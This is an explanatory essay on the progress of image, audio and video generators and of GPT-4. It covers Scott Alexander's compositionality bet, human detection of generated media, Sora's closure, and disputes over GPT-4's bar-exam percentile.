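Imagen, which Google announced in May 2022, replaced CLIP with T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. Google used T5-XXL without further training. An image network with 2 billion parameters generated a 64-by-64-pixel picture from T5-XXL's encoding of the prompt, and two smaller diffusion models enlarged it to 1,024 by 1,024. Saharia and colleagues tested text encoders and image networks of several sizes and found that enlarging the text encoder improved both realism and the match with the prompt considerably more than enlarging the image network did.

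They also compared T5-XXL with CLIP. The two got about the same automatic scores on captions of everyday photographs. But people preferred the T5-XXL pictures in all 11 categories of DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts that the researchers had written or collected to test things like colours, counting and positions. The improvement came from the part of the system that handles language, but the comparison doesn't show how much was due to learning from text and how much to size, because T5-XXL was much larger than CLIP's text encoder.

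Imagen's pictures were already fairly convincing. Saharia and colleagues showed people a real photograph and an Imagen picture with the same caption and asked which looked more real. People chose Imagen's about 39% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. Excluding captions that mentioned people raised the figure to about 44%, so Imagen's pictures of people were less convincing than its other pictures. The pictures were only 256 pixels wide, which hides many small faults.

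A month later, another Google team reached nearly the same quality without using diffusion to draw the picture. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) described Parti, a transformer that generates images by translating text tokens into image tokens. A 256-by-256-pixel picture contains 196,608 colour values. Parti's tokenizer divides it into a 32-by-32 grid of patches and replaces each patch with the closest of 8,192 learned patterns, which leaves 1,024 tokens. The transformer predicts these tokens one after another, as a language model predicts words, and a second network turns them back into pixels.

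Yu and colleagues trained Parti in four sizes, with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and image quality improved with each increase. In the best-known example, the prompt asked for a kangaroo holding a sign that says "Welcome Friends!" The smallest model drew unreadable marks on the sign, while the largest spelled the words correctly. That picture was a favourable case, since by default Parti made 16 pictures for each prompt and another network picked the best. Still, the largest Parti scored 7.23 on FID against Imagen's 7.27. The two designs were very different but did about equally well, so the improvement in 2022 can't have depended on one particular method.

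But FID is a poor measure of whether a picture follows its prompt. When Yu and colleagues paired each caption with a random real photograph, the photographs scored 2.47, far better than either system. They also retrieved the training picture that best fitted each caption, and these pictures did about as well as Parti's on an automatic test of how well pictures match their captions. Everyday captions, like those in the standard tests, describe scenes that someone has already photographed. Testing whether a program can combine parts in a new way requires unusual prompts, so both Google teams wrote their own.

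OpenAI improved the captions used to train DALL-E 3, which it released in autumn 2023. Captions on the web are often a few words about the main subject and leave out the background and the positions and colours of objects. A network can't learn to put the blue cube on the left from pictures whose captions never mention left. OpenAI trained a model to write long, detailed captions for its training pictures and used these for 95% of the training, keeping the original captions for the rest. On one automatic test of whether objects had the right colours, DALL-E 3 scored 81%, against 59% for DALL-E 2. OpenAI acknowledged that DALL-E 3 included other improvements, so not all of the gap is due to captions. DALL-E 3 still dropped or added letters in signs, and OpenAI again suspected that the text encoder's tokens caused this.

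The next large change was to generate images without a separate program. In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, the multimodal model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o generates images one piece after another, as Parti did, in the same model that processes the conversation. OpenAI claimed that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 objects in a picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. About two weeks earlier, Google had given developers access to image generation in one of its own multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash. In November it released a stronger Gemini image generator that could produce whole paragraphs of legible text. Neither company has published enough detail for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement came from merging the two programs and how much from model size and training data.

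### Scott Alexander's bet

In June 2022 Alexander wrote that a slightly better language model would probably fix DALL-E 2's confusion, and that he expected such problems to go away within months. A reader using the name Vitor called this naive, and the two bet $100 on who was right. Vitor thought the failures showed that the program had no internal model of the world, and that solving them might require solving AI as a whole.

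The terms were precise for an argument about understanding. On 1 June 2025 they would ask the best available image generator for five scenes, each in a set style:

- stained glass: a woman stands in a library, and the raven on her shoulder has a key in its mouth
- oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
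- 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that has lipstick on
- pixel art: a farmer inside a cathedral holds a red basketball

The program would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten was right in every detail. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, would settle any disagreement.

Three months later Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had let him try his prompts on Imagen and Parti, but Imagen's safety rules forbade human figures, so he replaced the people with robots. He counted three successes for Imagen: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Google had announced Imagen before he made the bet, so he concluded that the problem he and Vitor had argued about was probably already solved.

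His readers objected, and Surge AI asked its own workers to check. First it had them guess the prompts from the pictures alone. One worker described the bell as around the llama's neck and another as on its snout, and nobody saw a farmer or a cathedral. Then ten workers judged each picture against its prompt. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but only five accepted the best llama, and no one thought any robot looked like a farmer. Surge concluded that Imagen had clearly passed one prompt out of five. When 20 workers compared Imagen with DALL-E 2, they preferred Imagen's pictures for three prompts and DALL-E 2's for two, so Imagen's advantage was modest on this small sample.

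Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. The scores over the three years were as follows.

| Date | System | Prompts passed | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Parti | 2 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5, then 1 of 5 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
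| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

The January 2024 round settled a forecasting contest on whether any system would win the bet by the end of 2023. Traders on prediction markets had put the chance at 62%, and some were furious when the images still showed no bell on the llama's tail. By the end of 2024 the pictures were arguably good enough. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found Imagen 3's results fairly convincing but cautioned that a strict judge might not consider the basketball red enough.

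GPT-4o removed that doubt in June 2025 by getting all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern confirmed the result, although he too had to decide that the ball was red. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten that July, Alexander admitted that the judges had been right to reject the earlier systems, which had got some details right by luck.

The bet's terms left room for luck. A program that drew a scene correctly only once in 15 attempts would have about an even chance of passing that prompt in ten attempts, since 1 − (14/15)¹⁰ is about 0.5. GPT-4o's success on every prompt at the first attempt is therefore much better evidence than the three passes the bet required.

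Vitor's prediction failed because a system that nobody seriously calls AGI did what he had thought might require AGI. Alexander's original timing was also wrong, since he had expected the problem to take months and, by the standard he eventually accepted, it took almost three years. He was closer to right about the remedy, given how much a better language model improved Imagen.

Gary Marcus conceded the bet but disputed what it meant. Alexander had written that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole from its parts and the relations between them. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they or pictures like them could have entered the training data. He asked GPT-4o for new scenes. One had five characters in a row, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads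 and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o got this scene wrong in all four attempts, one of which gave the person two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4o's success, because the model also passed a new prompt from Marcus about a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Marcus's failed scene had several unusual parts. Nearly all bears in photographs have one head and nearly all bicycles have two wheels, so the program had to go against its training data several times in one picture. This resembles the old trouble with the lipstick, but a scene now has to be much stranger to cause it. Alexander also found a failure when he combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key in one prompt. He suspected something like a limit on working memory,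 which a program might overcome by drawing one part at a time and checking it. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

### Turning sound into tokens

Researchers improved generated speech and music by borrowing a different idea from language models. A recording is a long list of air pressure measurements, typically 24,000 a second, and predicting them one at a time is slow. A neural codec shortens the list. One network turns each brief slice of sound, called a frame, into a small set of numbers. The codec finds the closest match in a learned table and keeps only that entry's index. A second table encodes the error left by the first, a third encodes the error left by the second, and so on. Another network can turn the indices back into sound.

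These entry numbers are tokens, so a transformer can learn to predict them as it predicts pieces of words. VALL-E, a speech system that Microsoft described in January 2023, used a codec with 75 frames a second and eight tables, which produces 75 × 8 = 600 tokens a second. A three-second voice sample is therefore 1,800 tokens, a fortieth of the length of the original list. Even so, GPT-3 had room for only 2,048 tokens, which is less than three and a half seconds of speech.

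Developers therefore predict sound in stages. Google's AudioLM uses two kinds of token. The first, at 25 a second, comes from a network that captures roughly what is being said, or how a melody runs, but loses most of the detail. The second comes from a codec and preserves the sound of the voice and the room. AudioLM predicts the first kind for the whole passage, then fills in the second kind to match. The resulting audio was coherent overall and sounded realistic, although AudioLM learned without transcripts and users couldn't tell it what to say. In Google's test, listeners heard clips that began with three seconds of real speech and had to decide whether the rest was real or generated. They were right 51.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A simple detection program was right 98.6% of the time.

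*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced VALL-E, which added text input, and compared the method to GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples. The user supplies a sentence and a few seconds of a voice, and the model reads the sentence in that voice without any training on the speaker. It predicts the first of each frame's eight codes one frame at a time, then adds the other seven in seven passes, each covering all the frames at once. A ten-second sentence therefore takes 750 sequential predictions plus seven passes, instead of 6,000 sequential predictions.

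Microsoft trained VALL-E on about 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, and much of its advantage over earlier systems came from that scale. Listeners rated the similarity between its speech and the voice it was copying at 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.45 for the best earlier system and 4.5 for real recordings of the same person. VALL-E also copied the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the sample, so a sample recorded over a telephone produced speech that sounded like a phone call.

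VALL-E's main fault was that it skipped, repeated or slurred words. A speech recogniser got 5.9% of the words wrong in its output, compared with 2.2% in real recordings. Later systems reduced the problem, some by tracking which sound in the text they had reached. *VALL-E 2* (2024) claimed the first human parity on two standard sets of recordings, meaning that its scores equalled those of real speech. The claim came from the system's developers and concerns short sentences read aloud, which are an easier test than conversation, with its interruptions and changes of mood.

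Few music recordings come with captions describing how they sound. For MusicLM, announced in January 2023, Google used a network that gives a recording and its description similar lists of numbers, roughly as CLIP does for pictures. During training, MusicLM worked from the list for each recording, so it could learn from 280,000 hours of music without captions. When a user typed a description, MusicLM used the list for that text instead.

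MusicLM kept a style going for several minutes. When listeners compared how well pairs of clips fitted a description, they chose MusicLM's in 312 of 600 comparisons, but they chose real recordings in 472 of 600, so the difference was still easy to hear. MusicLM often ignored instructions about what to leave out or the order of events, and its singing was unintelligible. The companies Suno and Udio had largely solved the problem with singing by spring 2024, when both offered complete songs with clear vocals.

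### Can people still tell?

Tests from 2025 suggest that most people can pick out generated pictures only a little better than by guessing. In an online quiz whose results Microsoft published, about 12,500 people made some 287,000 judgments about single images and were right 62% of the time. The quiz mixed pictures from older and newer generators, so this figure probably overstates how well people do against the newest systems. The players also knew that some of the pictures were fake, which people scrolling through a news feed usually don't.

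Generated faces are even harder to spot. British psychologists asked 664 people to judge faces, some of them made with StyleGAN3, a generator older than the diffusion systems. Ordinary participants spotted only 31% of the fakes, and people with exceptional memories for faces spotted 41%. In separate groups given five minutes of training on common faults, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth, the figures were 51% and 64%. The pictures still had visible faults, but most people did not know where to look for them.

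Copied voices are about as convincing. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial program. Listeners thought that a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a generated voice as generated only about 60% of the time. In a London study with 80 voices, half of them generated, listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with only 62% of real ones. They judged 41% of the voices that were invented rather than copied from a real person to be human. In 2025, the programs were therefore still weak mainly at inventing new voices, which a fraudster imitating someone's relative doesn't need to do.

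The most quoted figure for music comes from a 2025 survey in which the streaming company Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos played three songs, two of them entirely generated, to 9,000 people in eight countries. Deezer reported that 97% of the listeners couldn't tell the difference. Someone guessing at random would get at least one of the three songs wrong 87.5% of the time, so the test is easy to fail, and the 97% doesn't mean that people misjudged 97% of songs. Deezer also promotes itself on labelling generated music, which gives it a reason to prefer an alarming number. Still, if the listeners could reliably hear the difference, far more than 3% of them would have passed.

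## Was convincing AI video as close as it looked?

In December 2022, Percy Liang told Stanford HAI that "we may be getting to a point next year" where people couldn't tell whether a human or a computer had made a video. He expected shorter videos to improve first, because connecting events far apart in time was still difficult.

Liang didn't specify which videos or viewers he meant, and the word "may" makes his forecast almost impossible to refute. A fair test is whether, by the end of 2023, ordinary viewers did little better than guessing when they tried to tell short AI-generated clips from real ones. They probably did much better than that then, but by 2026 the forecast was close to true for the best generators.

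### Three systems from autumn 2022

Liang could draw on three research systems, which Meta and Google had described within a few weeks of each other. In *Make-A-Video*, Singer, Polyak and colleagues (2022) at Meta first trained an image generator much like DALL-E 2 on captioned pictures, then added layers that connect one frame to the next and continued training on video clips without captions. The new layers had no effect at first, so the system produced 16 unrelated pictures for each prompt. Training on the clips turned these into successive frames.

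This saved Meta from collecting captioned video, but it also meant the system couldn't learn phrases whose meaning only shows in motion. Singer and colleagues gave the example of a person waving a hand from left to right rather than right to left.

*Imagen Video* (Ho, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google system built on the company's image generator, Imagen. It learned from captioned clips and produced wider, high-definition video. *Phenaki* (Villegas, Moraldo and colleagues, 2022) describes another Google system, which made much longer videos at a far lower resolution and let the user change the prompt partway through. In one example, a teddy bear swimming underwater morphs into a panda after the prompt changes.

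| System | Length | Frame size in pixels | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-A-Video | 76 frames, about 3 seconds at film speed | 768 × 768 | 2.3 billion captioned images and about 20 million clips without captions |
| Imagen Video | 128 frames, 5.3 seconds | 1,280 × 768 | 14 million captioned clips and about 460 million captioned images |
| Phenaki | Up to minutes | 128 × 128 | About 15 million captioned clips and 450 million captioned images |

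None of the three systems combined Phenaki's length with Imagen Video's sharpness, and none of the teams reported a test in which people compared generated clips with real ones. Meta's raters preferred Make-A-Video to CogVideo, an earlier Chinese system, for quality about 77% of the time on Meta's own prompts, but that comparison doesn't show whether the clips looked real. Villegas and colleagues wrote that Phenaki's output was "not yet indistinguishable from real videos", although they thought it was already possible to reach that standard for particular samples.

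A less visible result gave better support for Liang's optimism. Ho and colleagues trained versions of Imagen Video's first stage with 500 million, 1.6 billion and 5.6 billion parameters, and the larger versions scored clearly better on both video quality and match with the caption. Google had seen little benefit from enlarging the image network in Imagen, so video apparently had more room to improve through model size alone. This was a good reason to expect better video, but nobody could work out from it how much bigger a model would have to be to fool people.

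### Why video is harder than images

An Imagen Video clip has 128 frames of 1,280 × 768 pixels, or about 126 million pixels in total, 120 times as many as a 1,024 × 1,024 DALL-E 2 image. The computation can grow much faster than the number of pixels, because a standard transformer compares every token with every other. With 120 times as many tokens, it would make 120² = 14,400 times as many comparisons.

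The frames also have to be consistent with each other. An image generator can give a dog any plausible pattern of spots, but a video generator has to keep the same spots in every frame while the dog runs, turns and passes behind a tree. Differences that nobody would notice between separate pictures appear as flicker when the pictures play in sequence.

Enlarging a small video causes the same problem, because the program has to invent the fine detail. Singer and colleagues found that enlarging the frames together worked much better than enlarging them one at a time. They didn't have enough memory or high-resolution video to do this for the final enlargement, so they started every frame from the same random noise, which made the invented details more alike from frame to frame.

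Training data was another constraint. Villegas and colleagues noted that researchers had billions of captioned images, while a well-known collection of captioned video contained about 10 million clips. A one-sentence caption can describe a photograph fairly well, but it leaves out most of what happens in half a minute of video.

### How developers reduced the work

Imagen Video handles the size problem with a cascade, in which each model after the first enlarges the previous one's output. According to Google Research's *Imagen Video*, the first model makes 16 frames of 40 by 24 pixels, at three frames a second, for a total of 15,360 pixels. Six more models then add frames and detail until there are 8,192 times as many pixels. The first clip is small enough for the model to process all at once and determine what happens where, so the later models can work mostly with nearby pixels and frames.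 However, a distant face may cover only a pixel or two in the first version, and the later models have to generate detail that was never there.

Developers can also save computation by handling space and time separately. Suppose a clip has 16 frames, each cut into 256 patches. Comparing all 4,096 patches with each other takes about 16.8 million comparisons. If the network first compares patches within each frame and then compares each patch with those in the same position in other frames, it needs 16 × 256² + 256 × 16², or about 1.1 million. Make-A-Video used this approach because Singer and colleagues considered the full comparison impossible with the memory they had. But a moving object is usually in a different position in the next frame, so the network can only connect the two views indirectly.

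Phenaki compresses video before generating anything. Its encoder cuts the footage into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels that extend over two frames and turns each block into a token, much as Parti did with patches of a still picture. Eleven frames become 1,536 tokens, or about 140 per frame. OpenAI's 2020 experiment needed 256 tokens per frame for pictures with a quarter as many pixels. In tests by Villegas and colleagues, Phenaki's encoder produced slightly worse individual frames than one that compressed every frame separately, but much better motion.

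Phenaki's encoder handles the first frame separately, so it can treat a still image as a one-frame video. This let Phenaki learn from captioned pictures as well as video. It learned to animate pencil drawings from the pictures, although its training clips contained none. But too many pictures made the motion worse. On a standard error score for video, where lower is better, Phenaki scored 168.9 after training on video alone and 239.7 after training on an even mix of video and pictures.

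Later systems combined these methods. *Photorealistic Video Generation with Diffusion Models*, a 2024 conference paper, describes a diffusion model that works on images and video in a shared compressed form, and two more models that enlarge its output. OpenAI's Sora also used diffusion on compressed space-time patches.

Developers make longer videos by having the model continue from what it has already generated. *Video Diffusion Models* (2022), which preceded Imagen Video, introduced a way to do this with a diffusion model that produced a fixed number of frames at a time. Phenaki typically continued from the last five frames, which cover about 0.6 seconds at the eight frames a second of its training clips. If a woman walks behind a pillar for two seconds, the model has no record of her face when she reappears, apart from any description in the prompt. A video can therefore run for minutes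 without staying coherent, which is the difficulty Liang had pointed out.

Three years later, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *HiStream* that the computation required still made high-resolution video generation infeasible in practice. Their program generates a low-resolution version first and then sharpens it. It works through the video in chunks, keeping a fixed amount of earlier material in memory, and uses fewer denoising steps for later chunks. They reported that the fastest version ran 107.5 times as fast as the model they started from, with some loss of quality.

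### Runway, Sora and Veo

In 2023 the American company Runway released Gen-1, which restyled footage the user supplied, and Gen-2, which could generate a clip from text alone. Gen-2's clips initially lasted about four seconds. Runway made the technology usable for people who couldn't install a research model. Anastasis Germanidis, its co-founder and chief technology officer, wrote in The Batch's *Hopes for 2024* that generative video models had become publicly available for the first time in 2023. That isn't quite accurate, since Meta's researchers had been able to test the released version of CogVideo in 2022.

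The generated media that fooled many people in early 2023 were mostly audio and still images, not video. In a 1 May article in Fortune (2023), a Stanford professor listed a fake song by Drake and The Weeknd, a photograph that had won an international competition, and a picture of Pope Francis in a designer jacket. The professor mentioned fake video of a political candidate only as a future worry. The best-known generated video of that spring showed a grotesquely distorted Will Smith eating spaghetti.

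OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024 with clips of up to a minute, far longer and more detailed than Gen-2's. When customers got access that December, clips were limited to 20 seconds. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) called the February model "the first time video generation started to seem like it was working". OpenAI had an obvious interest in dating the breakthrough to its own product, but the remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that generated video was already indistinguishable from real footage in 2023.

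Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, could generate eight-second clips with speech and sound effects. OpenAI's Sora 2, released on 30 September, also produced both. Before these releases, people who wanted sound usually had to add it with another program, and matching speech to lip movements was especially awkward.

By 2026 several companies had systems of similar quality. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) lists August ratings for seven recent generators from the firm Artificial Analysis, which ranks silent clips using a version of the chess rating system. Grok Imagine 1.0, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had 1,221 points, Veo 3.1 had 1,213, and the Chinese systems Kling 3.0 and Wan 2.6 had 1,212 and 1,185. The best of the three freely downloadable models on the list, LTX 2.3, had 1,120. By the usual formula, people would prefer Grok Imagine to Veo in about 51% of comparisons and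 to LTX in about 64%. The list omits some systems, including Seedance 2.0 from the Chinese company ByteDance, which did especially well in one of the tests described below.

### What became of Sora

Sora is not on the list either, because OpenAI has withdrawn it. The company had launched Sora 2 with an app for making and sharing videos of oneself and one's friends. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), more than a million people downloaded it within about a week and a half, reaching that number faster than ChatGPT had. *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that monthly downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025 and had fallen to 1.1 million by February, and that the app earned about $2.1 million from purchases in its lifetime.

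OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app. Sam Altman reportedly told employees that closing it would free resources for the company's next AI models. Disney's plan to invest $1 billion and license its characters for use in Sora also collapsed. PocketGamer.biz's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video-generation app less than two years after launch* reports that OpenAI also closed the professional web version and intended to use its video techniques to train robots.

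Early reports said that people could still use the Sora 2 model through ChatGPT, but OpenAI's page now lists the Sora product as unavailable since 26 April and directs visitors to image creation instead. The Information's later report, *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, describes the withdrawal as part of a wider cut to side projects that used a lot of server capacity, while Google and xAI continued with video. Many people had wanted to try Sora, but few spent money on it. The closure is therefore better evidence about cost and demand than about the quality of the clips.

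### Can people tell which clips are real?

Four studies from 2026 asked people to tell real clips from generated ones. In August, 20 reviewers judged footage of disasters and other emergencies for *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* In September, Shykula and colleagues used silent five-second clips of one person speaking, as in an interview or a video blog. *Reality Perception Gap*, from November, had 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists label 22 clips. *Synthetic Realities*, also from November, used film, history and nature scenes and compared several ways of generating them.

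| Study and generated clips | Generated clips identified | Real clips identified | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*: freely downloadable models | 68.6% | 71.9% | 140.5 |
| The same study: commercial models | 52.9% | 71.9% | 124.8 |
| The same study: Seedance 2.0 alone | 40.7% | 71.9% | 112.6 |
| Shykula and colleagues: seven models | 52.6% | 76.0% | 128.6 |
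| *Reality Perception Gap*: all fakes | 44.5% | 66.9% | 111.4 |
| *Synthetic Realities*: clips made from a still image | 79% | 64% | 143 |
| The same study: clips made from text | 43% | 64% | 107 |

The sum matters because it is easy to score highly on generated clips by being suspicious of everything. One detection program in *Reality Perception Gap* labelled every clip fake, so it caught all the fakes but got every real clip wrong. Guessing gives an average sum of about 100, whatever the mix of answers, and a perfect score is 200.

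By this measure, the full title of the September paper, *DF26: We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, is an exaggeration. Its participants called about half of the generated clips fake but only about a quarter of the real ones, so they could sometimes tell the difference. People in the same study did much better with earlier fakes, identifying 74.5% and 69.8% of those in two other collections, which consist largely of altered or animated faces, while their accuracy on real clips was similar. A fully generated scene lacks the traces that a face swap can leave where the new face meets the original footage.

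Results were closest to guessing for clips made from text, the fakes in *Reality Perception Gap* and Seedance. These results come from fairly small or unusual tests, and accuracy varied a lot with the subject. Participants in *Synthetic Realities*, for example, identified 55% of the text-generated clips in film scenes, compared with 43% overall. They recognised real nature footage only about 48% of the time. Across the four studies, people labelled between 23% and 36% of real clips as generated. Liang had said that viewers expected a video to be real and that this assumption was starting to weaken. The studies can't show how far it has weakened in everyday life because participants were looking for fakes, as in Microsoft's picture quiz, but they do show that real footage no longer convinces everyone.

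These tests mostly used much newer systems than Gen-2, so they don't directly show how viewers would have judged the clips of 2023. But if people could still detect generated clips better than chance in 2026, they very likely could have done so with the four-second clips of 2023. Liang was right that short videos would become convincing first, but his date, which he offered only as a possibility, was too early, probably by two years or more.

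### Short clips and long scenes

A five-second clip of one person talking is also among the easier things to generate convincingly. Shykula and colleagues chose real footage without other people or on-screen text and based their prompts on it, so the generators never had to show one person handing an object to another or keep a room consistent from several angles. They also removed the sound, which might have revealed that some clips were generated.

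A detection test also can't measure how much control the user has over the video. Participants judge only whether a clip looks real, so a generator can do well even if its clips leave out half of what the user asked for. This is a much bigger problem for a film director who needs a particular actor to cross a particular room and pick up the cup from the previous shot than for someone who wants any believable flood for a fake news post.

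Computing time is a smaller obstacle for such a director. On a high-end graphics processor, Shykula and colleagues needed about 33 minutes to make a five-second clip with Wan 2.2, the slowest of the freely downloadable models they tested, and about three minutes with LTX 2.3. At Wan 2.2's rate, one processor would take about 25 days to make a 90-minute film if every clip were usable at the first attempt.

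Most generated clips weren't usable. In early 2024 OpenAI gave the Toronto group Shy Kids access to Sora, which they used to make *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Patrick Cederberg, a member of the group, guessed that they had generated about 300 times as much footage as they used. Newer models probably waste less, but audiences in 2024 were seeing a small selection of Sora's best output, assembled and corrected by human editors.

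## Was GPT-4 the jump in language ability that people expected?

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on most of the tests OpenAI reported in March 2023, and no better on a few. People who had expected a jump that year were therefore largely right, although the best-known result, a bar exam score in the top 10%, probably overstated its performance. The model's average prediction error did not improve abruptly, because it was very close to what OpenAI had forecast.

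### Exams, benchmarks and pictures

OpenAI gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 a set of exams written for people, without training GPT-4 specifically for them, and estimated how each model would have ranked among human candidates. On the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, GPT-4 reached about the 88th percentile and GPT-3.5 the 40th. On the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate schools, GPT-4 reached the 80th percentile and GPT-3.5 the 25th. In the 2020 semifinal of the American biology olympiad, GPT-4 ranked in the top 1% and GPT-3.5 around the 32nd percentile.

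On other tests, GPT-4 did little or no better than GPT-3.5. Both models scored 4 out of 6 for writing in the GRE, and 2 out of 5 in each of two high-school exams on English language and literature. GPT-4's rating in programming contests on the website Codeforces was still in the bottom 5%. On the 2022 AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school pupils, GPT-3.5 scored 36 out of 150 and GPT-4 scored 30, which is the average score for random guessing.

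OpenAI also reported results on standard benchmarks for language models. Before most of them, the model saw a few solved examples.

| Benchmark | Task | Solved examples shown | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 5 | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | 10 | 95.3% | 85.5% |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | School science questions | 25 | 96.3% | 85.2% |
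| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 5 | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 0 | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic (partial credit) | 3 | 80.9 | 64.1 |
| GSM-8K | School mathematics problems | 5 | 92.0% | 57.1% |

The MMLU result is the easiest to place in a trend. Chinchilla scored 67.5% in early 2022. A year later, the best score OpenAI could find for another developer's language model under the same conditions was 70.7%, and GPT-4 scored almost 16 points higher. OpenAI also machine-translated the questions into 26 other languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 beat the best English score of any earlier model.

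The difference was smaller in everyday use. OpenAI collected 5,214 user prompts, had both models answer them, and asked raters which answer the user would have wanted, without telling them which model wrote each one. The raters chose GPT-4's answer for 70.2% of the prompts. OpenAI had left out very short and very common prompts, such as greetings, where the two models would probably have been harder to tell apart.

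GPT-4 could also take in images, although it produced only text. In OpenAI's example, it explained why a photograph of a phone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port was funny. Images made little difference to most exam scores. With them, GPT-4 scored 163 rather than 157 on the quantitative GRE, but it scored slightly lower on the AMC 10 and a chemistry exam. ChatGPT users could not submit images until the autumn of 2023.

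Because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training secret, outsiders couldn't tell what had produced the improvement. If it came from a new method, the next model might improve further at little cost, but a gain that took a hundred times more computation would be expensive to repeat.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

A minority of the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI therefore scored the exams with and without those questions and reported the lower score, but this only corrects for questions that its check detected.

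The largest gap in the table, 35 points on GSM-8K, is also the least reliable. OpenAI included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data, and those questions are similar to the test questions, though not the same. GPT-4's prompts also included examples with the reasoning written out step by step, while OpenAI lists no such examples for GPT-3.5. Some of the 35 points therefore came from training on similar questions and from better prompting.

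Shortly after the launch, the software engineer Horace He tried GPT-4 on 20 of the easiest problems from Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The test was informal, and the recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain such a clean split.

Contamination is a less likely explanation for the bar exam result. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, GPT-4 took the July 2022 exam, which was given ten months after that date. It scored 297 out of 400 (OpenAI gives 298), well above the highest pass mark the journal mentions, Arizona's 273. The result also came sooner than Daniel Martin Katz, one of the researchers who ran the test, had expected. According to Chicago-Kent College of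 Law's *Just the Beginning*, he wrote in December 2022 that a language model might pass the multiple-choice part within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so within about three.

### The top 10% of which test takers?

GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam is much less well supported than its score. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain where its figure came from. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that a score near 298 reaches the 90th percentile on an Illinois chart for the February exam. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so the same score ranks much higher among February test-takers.

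Martínez then compared GPT-4 with other groups, taking the July figures from another Illinois chart. He estimated a bell curve of scores for first-time candidates and for people who had passed, using national averages and New York's pass rates.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
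| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

By this estimate, GPT-4 scored about as well as an average new lawyer on the exam as a whole, but only as well as a weak one on the written half. The low written score fits the lack of progress on the GRE essay and the English exams. It is also the least certain part of the result, because the lawyers who graded GPT-4's answers for the study had no official marking scheme. They compared its work with successful answers from Maryland whose exact marks were unpublished, and at first they knew which answers came from the model.

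VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. His estimates rest on assumptions, such as the bell curve, but his main objection holds without them. "Test takers" suggests everyone who takes the exam, and a February group of mostly people who have failed before represents them poorly.

Martínez confirmed the multiple-choice score itself. In 50 runs, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original study. But when he only asked it to answer each question, it got 70.9% right, and when he added solved examples and a detailed template, it got 79.5%. Among first-time candidates, that difference would move GPT-4 from the 64th percentile to the 87th.

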